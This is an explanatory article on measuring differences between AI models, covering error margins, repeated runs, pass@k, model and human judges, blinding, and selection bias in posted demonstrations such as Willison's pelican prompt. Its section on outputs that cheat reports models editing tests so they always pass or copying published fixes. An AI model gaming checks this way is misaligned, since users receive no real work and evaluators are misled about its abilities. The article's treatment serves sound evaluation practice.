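| Tasks | Runs of each model per task | Total runs | Margin for this kind of work | Margin for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | ±19 | ±17 |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | ±12 | ±7.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 400 | ±9.6 | ±7.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | ±8.7 | ±7.6 |
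| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | ±9.3 | 0 |

After the test, the tester can calculate the margin without knowing V, wA or wB. They can find the difference between the models' success rates on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those n differences by √n. The result includes both kinds of variation, even if each model had only one run. V, wA and wB are mainly useful for planning.

With one run each, only the tasks on which the models got different results affect the measured difference. Suppose that, out of 40 tasks, only the newer model succeeds on 11 and only the older one on 5. The newer model leads by 6/40, or 15 points. The standard error is

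√( 11 + 5 − (11 − 5)²/40 ) / 40 ≈ 0.097,

so the interval runs from about −4 to 34 points. A lead of 11 wins to 5 sounds convincing, but it is still compatible with the older model being slightly better.

The same calculation works for one of Chen's reruns. The result changed for 57 of the 624 patients, which works out to 34 whom only the full system got right and 23 whom only the reduced system got right. The difference is 1.8 points, with a margin of about ±2.4, so the interval includes zero, as it should.

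### New tasks or more runs

Of the three rows in the table that use 400 runs, the one with 200 tasks and one run of each has the smallest margin for the kind of work. Random variation between runs adds (wA + wB)/(nk) to the squared standard error, which depends only on the total number of runs. The choice of tasks adds V/n, which only new tasks can reduce. Even with unlimited repeats, 40 tasks would give a margin of ±9.3, which is wider than the margin from 200 tasks with one run each.

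This assumes that tasks are free, but someone has to find them, prepare the files and decide what counts as success. If preparing a task costs t and running and scoring one attempt costs r, the best number of runs per task is about

k = √( (wA + wB)/V × t/(2r) ).

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes of a person's time to prepare and each output takes 5 minutes to score (invented figures). With the variances above, k is 3.2, so three runs of each model would be sensible. If a program scores the outputs, r is small and more runs make sense. Repeated runs also show which tasks a model can do reliably, a benefit this formula doesn't account for.

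Sometimes only these 40 tasks matter. A firm may have 40 reports that it produces every month and want to know which model does those 40 better. There is then no uncertainty about the choice of tasks, so V drops out:

√( [(wA + wB)/k] / n )

With five runs of each model, the margin falls from ±12 to ±7.6 points, and more runs can reduce it as far as the firm likes. The tester needs at least two runs per task to calculate this margin, because a single run gives no measure of how much a model's results vary on the same task.

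Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of all 500 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two agents, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points per run, detecting a 10-point difference takes one run of each agent, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A tester who does this many runs could be confident that one agent does better on those 500 software repairs and still be unsure whether it does better on software repairs in general.

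Most claims about models, including Willison's, are about a kind of work rather than a fixed list of tasks, so the margin that includes V is the right one for them.

### Shared and related tasks

Giving both models the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty in the comparison, because a hard task usually lowers both scores. In the invented example, suppose both models succeed about half the time. With five runs of each task, the margin would be about ±12 points if the models shared the same 40 tasks and ±16 if each had its own 40. With one run of each task, the margins would be about ±19 and ±22. Sharing tasks helps more with five runs because it can't remove the luck in individual runs, and that luck is a smaller part of the total uncertainty when there are more runs.

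The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The photos in Epoch AI's furniture test aren't, because they show only three builds. As evidence about furniture in general, they may be worth little more than three tasks. Ten invoices from one supplier have the same problem.

If the 40 tasks come in eight groups of five, and the true differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, V contributes three times as much, because 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. With five runs of each model, the margin grows from ±12 to about ±18 points.

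To allow for this, the tester can average the differences within each group and treat each average as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the eight averages divided by √8. With only eight groups, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either side of the overall average, rather than 1.96. Groups of different sizes also need weights. It is usually better to collect tasks from more suppliers, projects or clients in the first place.

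### Deciding the numbers in advance

The tester should choose n and k before the main test. The calculation starts from the margin that the claim requires, written as a fraction:

n = (1.96 / margin)² × [V + (wA + wB)/k]

In the invented example, a margin of ±10 points requires 150 tasks if each model is run once on each task, 73 tasks with three runs, or 58 with five. Halving the margin to ±5 points requires four times as many tasks.

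A small pilot can supply rough values for w and V. With two runs of each task, w is half the share of tasks on which a model succeeded once and failed once. V is the variance of the observed differences between the models, minus (wA + wB)/2. If the pilot has only 20 tasks, it is safer to plan for somewhat larger values than these. If the tester keeps only tasks with mixed results, w will be higher in the main test than in the pilot.

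If each model attempts each task once, the part of the formula in square brackets is at most the share of tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If this happens on about 40% of tasks, the tester can use 0.40 in place of the bracketed part.

A test with a margin of ±10 points will miss a true 10-point difference about half the time, because chance will make the measured difference smaller than 10 points and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires using 2.8 instead of 1.96 in the formula, and the expected difference instead of the margin. With one run of each model, the example then requires 77 tasks for a 20-point difference and 306 for a 10-point difference.

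Showing that two models are about equal takes just as many tasks. If a tester measures no difference on 40 tasks, with a margin of ±19 points, the open-weight model may still be as much as 19 points worse. If "competitive" means no more than 10 points behind, and the models really are equal, the tester would again need about 306 tasks for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above −10. Many informal tests that find two models "about the same" use too few tasks to support that conclusion.

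Adding tasks until one model is clearly ahead makes a false winner more likely. Suppose a tester divides a test into five equal batches. After each batch, they calculate a 95% interval for the difference in scores, using all results so far, and they stop as soon as it excludes zero. If the models are equally good, the tester will still declare a winner about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check at the end. A tester who wants to be able to stop early should use a stricter threshold at each check.

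The number of runs may also depend on how slow the model is. Willison's default pelican took 21 minutes. At that speed, running 40 tasks five times each would occupy the machine for 70 hours. Turning reasoning off would cut this to less than 8 hours, but that would test a different setting.

### Succeeding on average, once or every time

The success rate is the right measure when a person gives the model a job once and uses whatever comes back. Researchers call it pass@1. They also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

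For one task with success rate p, and independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The tester has to estimate these from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in c of m runs on a task, Bjarnason and colleagues take every possible set of k runs and count the share with at least one success, or with only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

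Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six successes in ten runs and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The tester then averages the results over all the tasks.

These are the figures for two of the set-ups in the coding study:

| Model and harness | All five attempts succeed | Average success | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
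| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The measured figures are much closer together, so the model must solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. More attempts would help only with the tasks in between.

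The choice of measure can decide which model wins. In a hypothetical example, one model always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while a second has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at any task. The first model wins on average success. If each task is attempted five times and all five attempts must succeed, the first model also wins, 60% to 3%. If only one of the five has to succeed, the second model wins, 97% to 60%.

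Measuring whether at least one run succeeds is reasonable when a good result is easy to recognise, for example when a program must pass automatic tests, but it is a poor measure when checking an answer takes as long as doing the work. Success on every run matters for unattended jobs, such as filing scanned PDFs at TerminalBytes, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

Both models should have the same number of attempts unless the question is about cost. Comparing the best of five open-weight outputs with a single output from an older closed model would favour the open-weight model, even if the two were equally good. For question (c), which model is the better choice now, five attempts by one model may be fair if they cost no more in total than one attempt by the other, including the work of choosing among the five. Unequal numbers of runs don't bias the average success rate, which is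 one reason to report it in every comparison.

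## Judging the outputs

To measure a success rate, someone has to judge which runs succeeded, and practical work rarely has one right answer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks for OpenAI from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. One task, published in full in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is for the sound technician of a touring band. The model reads a description of five musicians and their equipment, then has to draw a one-page stage plan with numbered lists of inputs and outputs, and two good technicians would draw different plans.

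### Four ways to score an output

| Method | What the tester would ask about the stage plan |
|---|---|
| Working check | Is the file a PDF that opens, with one landscape page? |
| Rubric fixed in advance | Does the drummer have a microphone? Do the monitor numbers run counterclockwise from stage right? |
| Blind choice | Which of two plans would a technician rather send to the venue, without knowing who made them? |
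| Repair time | How many minutes does a technician need to make the plan usable? |

A program can check whether an output works, which makes the check cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time. Such a check can also test much more than whether a file opens. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has models act on photos and screenshots in simulated phone apps. A program then compares the apps' contents before and after to see whether the changes match what the job called for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office software in which the program also checks for damage, and any forbidden change reduces the score to zero. Without that rule, a model could send the right invoice, delete a customer's record and still pass.

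Automated checks miss any quality that nobody has written a test for, such as whether a report is readable. They can also reject good work because its format is unexpected, as happened when GPT-4 put backticks around its code.

A rubric is a list of things the output must contain or get right. Writing it before the runs stops the tester from adding requirements that favour a preferred model. The score depends heavily on whether the output has to meet every item, because two models that meet almost the same share of items can differ widely in how many tasks they complete in full. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, built with the legal AI company Harvey, whose rubrics have a median of 55 yes-or-no items. If a model had an independent 98% chance of meeting each item, it would meet all 55 in 33% of tasks. At 99%, it would do so in 58%.

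Rubrics miss mistakes that their writers didn't foresee. In Harvey's studies, when lawyers preferred one thorough answer to another, one of the main reasons they gave was that the other contained made-up facts. A list of required points doesn't catch these, so the current version of the legal test adds a separate search for statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. One serious error of this kind sets the task's score to zero.

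A blind choice between two outputs reflects qualities that nobody thought to list as criteria. However, it only shows which output is better, and both may be unusable. GDPval partly solves this by comparing each model's work with a professional's.

Repair time comes closest to what a buyer wants to know in question (c), about the better choice now. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate savings for a person who tries a model, reviews the result and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, and ignoring the wait for the model, the expected time is

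r + (1 − p)h

where r is the time to review the output, p is the chance that it's acceptable and h is the time to do the job from scratch. GDPval tasks take a professional 7 hours on average. If a review takes one hour (an invented figure), the attempt saves time whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. At 40%, the expected time is 5.2 hours.

The formula counts an output with one wrong label as a total loss, although somebody could fix it in a minute. Timing the repairs is more informative, with h as the upper limit. The same person should repair both models' outputs and alternate which model's comes first, because the second repair of the same task goes faster. Errors that the person doesn't notice add nothing to repair time, so someone else should check a sample of the finished work.

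### Hiding which model made the output

A judge who knows that one output came from a famous closed model may expect it to be better. Removing the names helps, but the output itself can still reveal the model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but warned that graders might still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

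Models released a year apart are probably easier to tell apart, because makers change how their models format answers and how much they write. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o used the fewest output tokens of any model, about 1,200 per task. But length isn't a reliable sign of age, since GPT-5.5 Instant, from June 2026, used only slightly more. Other clues include mentions of old software versions, the latest events an answer refers to, and stock phrases at the beginning and end.

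The tester can safely remove model names and file metadata, as well as any greeting or closing offer of help unless the task is to write a message. If layout isn't part of the task, the tester can also give both outputs the same font and file format. The tester should use the same script to make these changes to every output and keep the originals.

Other differences are part of the work being judged. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. A grader who had seen a few of these PDFs would recognise the next one, but removing the squares would hide a real defect from the score. Length and tone are also hard to remove from a letter or a report. If a tester asks a language model to rewrite both reports in one style, the judge is partly scoring the rewrite, which may also fix or introduce mistakes.

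A simple test of the blinding is to ask judges, after each choice, which model they think made which output. With two models and 100 independent guesses, judges who can't tell the models apart would nearly always get between 40 and 60 right. A much higher number means judges can recognise the models, though they may only be assuming that the better output came from the newer one, so it helps to ask for the reason behind each guess.

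### Order, length and style

Model judges often change their choice when the same two outputs appear in the opposite order. Doroshenko's newsletter lists results from a test of this effect by the benchmark maker Lechmazur. The steadiest of the 27 models, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, changed its choice in 19.8% of cases. Judges probably change their choice more often when the two outputs are close in quality, so the rate on a tester's own outputs could be quite different.

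Artificial Analysis puts the two submissions in random order. This keeps a judge's preference for one position from favouring either model on average, but the comparisons it affects are then decided at random. If order decides a fifth of all comparisons and a model wins 70% of the rest, its overall win rate falls to 66%. Judging each pair in both orders costs twice as much but identifies the affected pairs, which the tester can count as ties.

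A longer answer can score higher under a rubric because it has more chances to mention a required item. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores answers to health questions. To measure how length affects a particular judge, a tester can take about 50 outputs, write a padded version of each with more words but no new content, and have the judge choose between the two. A judge that prefers the padded version more than half the time has a problem, since padding should make an output slightly worse.

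With a few hundred comparisons, the tester can also estimate how much a difference in length changes the odds of winning, then calculate the result for outputs of equal length. Both the raw and adjusted results are worth reporting, because the longer output may be longer for a good reason, and the adjustment can then remove a real advantage.

GDPval gives some idea of how much presentation matters to human experts. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work, look at images of its pages and avoid unusual characters. Black squares no longer appeared in its files, and the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Since the prompt also asked for correct content, presentation may account for only part of the gain.

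A model judge may also favour outputs from models made by the same company. Artificial Analysis checked the three judges in its legal test for this and found little bias. The judges on GDPval-AA come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so if they have this bias, it works against open-weight models from other companies. A tester comparing GPT-5 with Qwen should use either a judge from a third company or two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba.

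### How experts graded GDPval

The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks. Experts in each occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices, which took over an hour per comparison on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which take about 2,000 hours of experts' time.

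The study included the three candidates for the best closed model of August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with judges rating 47.6% of its outputs as good as the professional's or better. It was especially strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The model that Qwen 3.8 27B would have to match therefore depends partly on how much the judges care about layout. The set-ups also differed. The researchers ran Claude through its own app to use its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code tool.

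OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' place. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the automated grader as a full substitute.

The five-point gap in agreement understates the gap in accuracy. Suppose that every pair has one better output, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

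q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.71 when q is 0.82. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time must pick the better output about 75% of the time. On these assumptions, the experts are wrong in 18% of cases and the automated grader in 25%.

A judge's random mistakes make two models look more alike. If one model's output is really better in 70% of pairs, a judge that is right 75% of the time will prefer that model in only 60% of them. More comparisons make the 60% estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 70%.

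### From choices to ratings

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks, but the judges are models. Each model being tested does each task once in Artificial Analysis' harness, which includes web search and a code tool. For each comparison, the software draws one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge sees the task, the reference files and two models' outputs, then picks the better output.

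Artificial Analysis turns the choices into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The software finds the ratings that make the observed choices most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The current version also allows for judges sometimes picking the weaker output. Since the formula uses only differences, one rating has to be set by hand, and Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

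In late November 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was third on GDPval-AA with 1856 points (±27), and Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866 (±26). A 10-point lead would mean winning about 51% of the time, and the margins of error are much too wide to establish even that. An updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also open-weight, was eleventh with 1746.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a laptop. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its size as about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B. Kimi's rating is good evidence that open-weight models are close to the frontier on this test, but we can't infer much from it about whether Willison's 17 GB file could match GPT-5.

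Ratings from different versions of a test aren't comparable. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) rated that model 1520. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it 1190, which is 330 points lower, although the model hadn't changed. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version of the test, introduced in June, set human experts at about 1000 and replaced a single judge with three.

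Even within one version, a rating depends on which opponents are included. In an invented example, an open-weight model beats an older closed model in 60% of comparisons. If the test includes only these two, the open-weight model rates about 70 points higher. Then the tester adds a third model, which loses to the open-weight model 60% of the time and to the older model 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the formula puts the models in order of their total wins:

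- open-weight model: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- older closed model: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3

The older model now rates about 25 points higher, although it still loses most direct comparisons with the open-weight model. This can happen because the formula gives each model a single number, even though models have different strengths and weaknesses.

After an initial phase, Artificial Analysis mostly compares models with similar ratings, which ranks a long list efficiently. But a 2024 model and a 2026 model will then seldom be compared directly, so the gap between their ratings is inferred largely from chains of comparisons with other models. To support a claim about two particular models, the tester should compare their outputs directly and report the share of wins, ties and losses.

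### Separating judge error from model variation

When a model passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, either its output or the judging may have changed. The tester can tell these apart by having some outputs judged twice, without telling the judge the first verdict.

Let D be the share of tasks on which two separate runs, each judged once, get different verdicts. Let d be the share of outputs that get different verdicts when the same judge scores them twice. The average variance of a single scored run is D/2, and the judge's inconsistency contributes d/2 to that variance. If D is 30% and d is 10% (invented figures), a third of the variance comes from the judge. Using a more consistent judge, or averaging several verdicts on each output, would then reduce the variance almost as much as some of the extra runs would.

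*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) measured how much repeated judging varies. Three open-weight models each marked the same 200 attempts at olympiad proofs four times, with a correct solution for reference. Human experts had already marked the attempts. A single judge's agreement with the humans typically varied by about 2 percentage points from one round to the next. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement ranged from 83% to 88%. Some of this variation may have come from differences between the companies hosting the models, because Grayzel allowed requests to go to different ones.

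Requiring a proof to pass all three judges reduced the typical variation to 0.9 points. It also made the verdicts stricter, so the tester has to apply the same rule to both models.

A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, the human graders passed 34%. Grayzel's error rates imply that DeepSeek V4 Flash also passed about 34%, GPT-OSS-120B about 42% and Gemma 4 31B about 51%. A tester who used DeepSeek to judge the older model last year and Gemma to judge the newer one now could find a 17-point improvement even if the two models were equally good. This is another reason to rescore old outputs alongside the new ones, with the same judge.

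### Checking a judge against people

Repeated judging can't reveal a consistent bias, so someone who knows the work has to score part of the sample:

1. Draw outputs at random, the same number from each model. Fifty from each is a reasonable start.

2. Have a person score them with the same rubric as the model judge, without seeing its verdicts or the models' names. A second person should score some of the same outputs, because the judge's agreement with people means little without knowing how often people agree with each other.

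3. Compare the judge's agreement with what a trivial rule would achieve. On Grayzel's 200 proofs, failing everything would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

 κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans on 87.5% of the proofs. Chance agreement was about 56%, so its kappa was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and a grader that failed every proof would get 0.

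4. Calculate the judge's error rates for each model separately: how often it passes that model's good outputs, s, and how often it passes the bad ones, f.

The last step matters most for a comparison. Suppose that two models both really succeed 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the good outputs from either. It also passes 10% of the older model's bad outputs, which look bad, and 40% of the newer model's, which look professional (invented figures). The judge then reports 58% for the older model and 70% for the newer one. The tester can correct each result with

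true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the newer model this gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%. But with 50 outputs from each model, only about 20 would be bad, and the estimate of f would have a margin of about ±21 points. That is enough to detect a strong bias but not to correct for it precisely. If the check finds a strong bias, the tester should have people score more outputs or change the judge.

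A cheap judge can pass this check. GPT-OSS-120B marked the 200 proofs for $0.32 and Claude Opus 4.7 marked them for $32.45, yet their pass-or-fail decisions agreed with the humans about equally often. The correct solutions probably helped. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than frontier models. When a task has a known answer or a good human example, the judge should see it.

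### Outputs that cheat

Some outputs pass the check without completing the task. A model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that they always pass, or find the published repair online and copy it, as DeepSeek and Qwen models did in Liu and Han's early runs. A judge who sees only the final file may not notice.

How evaluators score runs in which a model cheats can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

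If a model completes 50 of 100 runs honestly, cheats in 20 and fails in 30, its success rate is 70% when cheating counts as success and 50% when it counts as failure. Leaving out the 20 cheating runs gives 50/80, or 62.5%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and it may have cheated because it couldn't do them.

For questions (a) and (c), cheating should count as failure, since the user didn't get the work. It can be worse than an ordinary failure if the user believes the job is done, so the tester should report the number of cheating cases separately. For question (b), which concerns what the weights can do, it is best to close the loophole and rerun both models on every affected task. Rerunning only the model that cheated would give it a second chance that the other model didn't get.

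The tester should write down what counts as cheating before the runs, because it isn't always obvious. For example, a task may allow searching the web for documentation but not for the finished solution. In Artificial Analysis' version of FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, a scanner checks the record of each attempt and gives zero to any in which the model looked up the solution.

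Testers also have to check both models for cheating equally thoroughly. An open-weight model's full reasoning is usually available, while makers of closed models often show only a summary of it, or nothing. A tester who reads all the available reasoning may catch more cheating by the open-weight model, even if the closed one cheats just as often. It's fairer to base the comparison on evidence available for both, such as the commands each model ran and the files it changed.

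## What a single demonstration can show

Readers usually meet a claim about an open-weight model as a demonstration, meaning one output, or a few, that somebody posted. Suppose that the output is real, that the model didn't cheat and that a competent judge has passed it. People may still use it to support any of these claims:

- The model can do the task at least sometimes.
- The model does the task reliably.
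- The model succeeds at the task more often than another model does.

One success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

A single success shows very little about a model's reliability. Statisticians would normally treat 5% as the lowest success rate compatible with that result (the 95% lower bound), since a model with that rate would succeed on 1 attempt in 20. The result also hardly helps to distinguish a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds half the time, because the first is less than twice as likely to produce it.

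By the same reasoning, if all n runs succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n), and if all n fail, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | If all succeed, the success rate is at least | If all fail, the success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

Someone who wants to show that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time would therefore need 29 successes in a row.

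A single trial of two models is just as weak. If each succeeds half the time, they get different results in

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

of all trials, so half of all such posts would show a winner where there is none. Now suppose that one model succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. Only the better model succeeds in 35% of trials, only the worse one in 15%, and they tie in the rest. When a single trial does produce a winner, it is the wrong one 30% of the time.

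### Showing that a model can't do something

People who present a demonstration often also claim that the best models of a year ago couldn't have done the task. That claim is much harder to support, because it means the older model's success rate is zero or very low. If the older model fails in all 30 of 30 runs, its true success rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and even then the limit applies only to the prompt, harness and settings that the tester used.

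A small change to the input can turn a failure into a success. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee describes giving ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay of his and asking who wrote it. ChatGPT suggested two other journalists, but it named Lee when he added four more paragraphs. If he had stopped after the first answer, he could have reported that ChatGPT didn't recognise his writing.

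Willison (2026) ran a much larger test that shows the same problem. He asked Qwen 3.8 27B to add two numbers of 1 to 13 digits each and give the answer in words. With reasoning off, Qwen attempted 30 sums for each of the 169 combinations of lengths and got 24% of the 5,070 sums right. It failed all 30 for about half of the combinations, including two 13-digit numbers. With reasoning on, it attempted one sum for each combination and got 167 of the 169 right, including the one with two 13-digit numbers. The earlier failures showed only that Qwen couldn't do these sums without reasoning.

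Willison was repeating an experiment that Colin Frasier had run on GPT-4o more than two years earlier, with the same question and the same number of sums. Frasier's published results average about 50%. Qwen, the open-weight model, scored 24% with reasoning off and 99% with it on, so whether the older frontier model wins depends on that setting. GPT-4o had no reasoning setting, so both comparisons are legitimate, but a post that reported only one would mislead readers.

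In the second part of Willison's test, Qwen made two mistakes in 169 single runs. One was on a 2-digit number plus an 8-digit number. Qwen tried only one sum of those lengths, and Willison expected a second run to give different results, so the mistake doesn't show that Qwen has trouble with such sums. But the 169 runs together give a fairly precise estimate of its overall success rate, somewhere between 96% and 99.9%.

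### Selection among attempts and people

A success is weaker evidence of reliability if nobody says how many attempts came before it. If someone runs a model once and would post the result either way, a model that succeeds 80% of the time is four times as likely to produce a success as one that succeeds 20% of the time. If they make ten attempts and post the best one, the better model is only 1.12 times as likely to produce a success, because the weaker model will succeed at least once 89% of the time and the better model almost always will.

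Selection also happens when everyone makes just one attempt. If 100 people each try something that works 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. On average, five will have a success to post, and the other 95 will have little reason to mention their failures. Each of the five can truthfully say that the model did it on the first try.

Judging models by posted successes favours whichever model more people are trying. Suppose two models each succeed at a difficult job 2% of the time, and 1,000 people try it on the new model while 50 try it on the older one. The new model will succeed about 20 times and the older one about once, so anyone judging by the posts would think the new model was far better.

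What a demonstration can show also depends on the kind of task. In *It's just a model*, jmduke (2026) recalls that feeds filled with games and 3D renders when GPT-6 Astra came out, and that using the model was then a let-down. He points out that social platforms reward videos and animations, and that most viewers can't tell how much of an impressive scene comes from the model rather than the software it builds on. Reliability at routine work, such as filing PDFs correctly every day, is hard to show in a video.

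Companies also choose which results to show. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved several open mathematical problems, it didn't list the problems Astra had tried and failed to solve, though one of its researchers acknowledged there were some. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, called this "a numerator without a denominator". He accepted that solving the problems was impressive, but said that without a list of the failures nobody could tell how much of mathematics the result covered.

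Marcus also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable, a model that was already public, to reproduce about half of the results within a day, working as best he could from OpenAI's brief description. OpenAI's announcement hadn't tested whether earlier models could match Astra's results, though many readers had assumed that none could. Alpöge had a large advantage because he knew which problems an AI had already solved. Marcus suggests that finding those problems may have been much of the achievement.

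### The pelican prompt

The best-known demonstration is Willison's request to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which he has given to almost every major new model for the past few years. An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that produces only text can draw one. According to the summary of his 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he chose the subject because bicycles need their parts in the right places, pelicans are hard to draw, and a pelican isn't built to ride a bicycle. He had become dissatisfied with leaderboards and wanted results he could look at and compare directly.

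Willison has never presented his pelican prompt as a rigorous test, and in July 2026 he described it as "deeply unscientific". That spring, a Qwen model on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day, and he offered the two pictures to anyone who had "inadvisably" been treating the prompt as a robust way to test models. He once made the comparison more systematic by having GPT-4.1 Mini choose the better picture in 500 pairs drawn from about 30 pelicans, which cost 18 cents. He then turned the choices into a ranking. More comparisons made the ranking of those pictures more precise, but they couldn't show whether a model would draw an equally good pelican next time.

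The pelicans are weak evidence for Willison's remark about Qwen and the best models of 2025, because the drawings weren't chosen in the same way. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, from November 2025, Willison named a GPT-5 drawing as his favourite from a large collection. It has a correctly shaped frame and a pelican that is clearly pedalling. The Qwen 3.8 27B drawing is just the one he got when he reviewed the model in August 2026. Even if the GPT-5 drawing is better, selection could be the reason.

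People also suspect AI companies of training for famous prompts. Willison noticed in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers* (2026) that a pelican on a bicycle appears in one of OpenAI's videos about Astra. In 2025 he had argued that a company training for the prompt would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and a big drop in quality would reveal the training. He had only been making spot checks, but in 2026 someone ran this test properly.

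### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, one of them Willison's. He gave each prompt three times to seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The experiment cost about $80. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense, and Castillo averaged the three scores.

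The raw scores gave no sign of special training. Pelicans came sixth out of the eight animals, bicycles fifth out of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd out of the 48 combinations. But pelicans may be harder to draw than cats, so a model specially trained on pelicans could still draw them worse than cats.

To allow for this, Castillo fitted a regression in which a drawing's expected score is the sum of

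- the general level of the lab that made the model
- the level of that combination of animal and vehicle across all the labs
- the lab's own boost on pelicans, if the drawing has one
- the lab's own boost on bicycles, if it has one
- an extra boost for the pelican on a bicycle.

In an invented example, the average lab scores 3.2 on the famous prompt for a pelican on a bicycle. One lab scores 0.3 points above average on all drawings, plus another 0.1 for pelicans and 0.1 for bicycles, so its expected score on that prompt is 3.7. If it scores 4.2, the extra 0.5 might be a sign of training on that exact prompt.

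None of the seven labs had a clear boost of this kind. The largest was GLM-5.2's, at 0.35 points, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. The boosts on pelicans were all between −0.11 and 0.14. On bicycles, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a boost of 0.27 with a p-value of 0.022, which would pass the usual 5% threshold in a single test. But Castillo ran 21 tests, and about one in 20 would pass by chance alone. The standard correction for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that.

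People had also suspected that models were copying a memorised picture, because the pelican always seems to face right. All 21 pelicans on bicycles did, and no other combination had every drawing facing the same way. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters, so Castillo didn't think the pelican result was strange.

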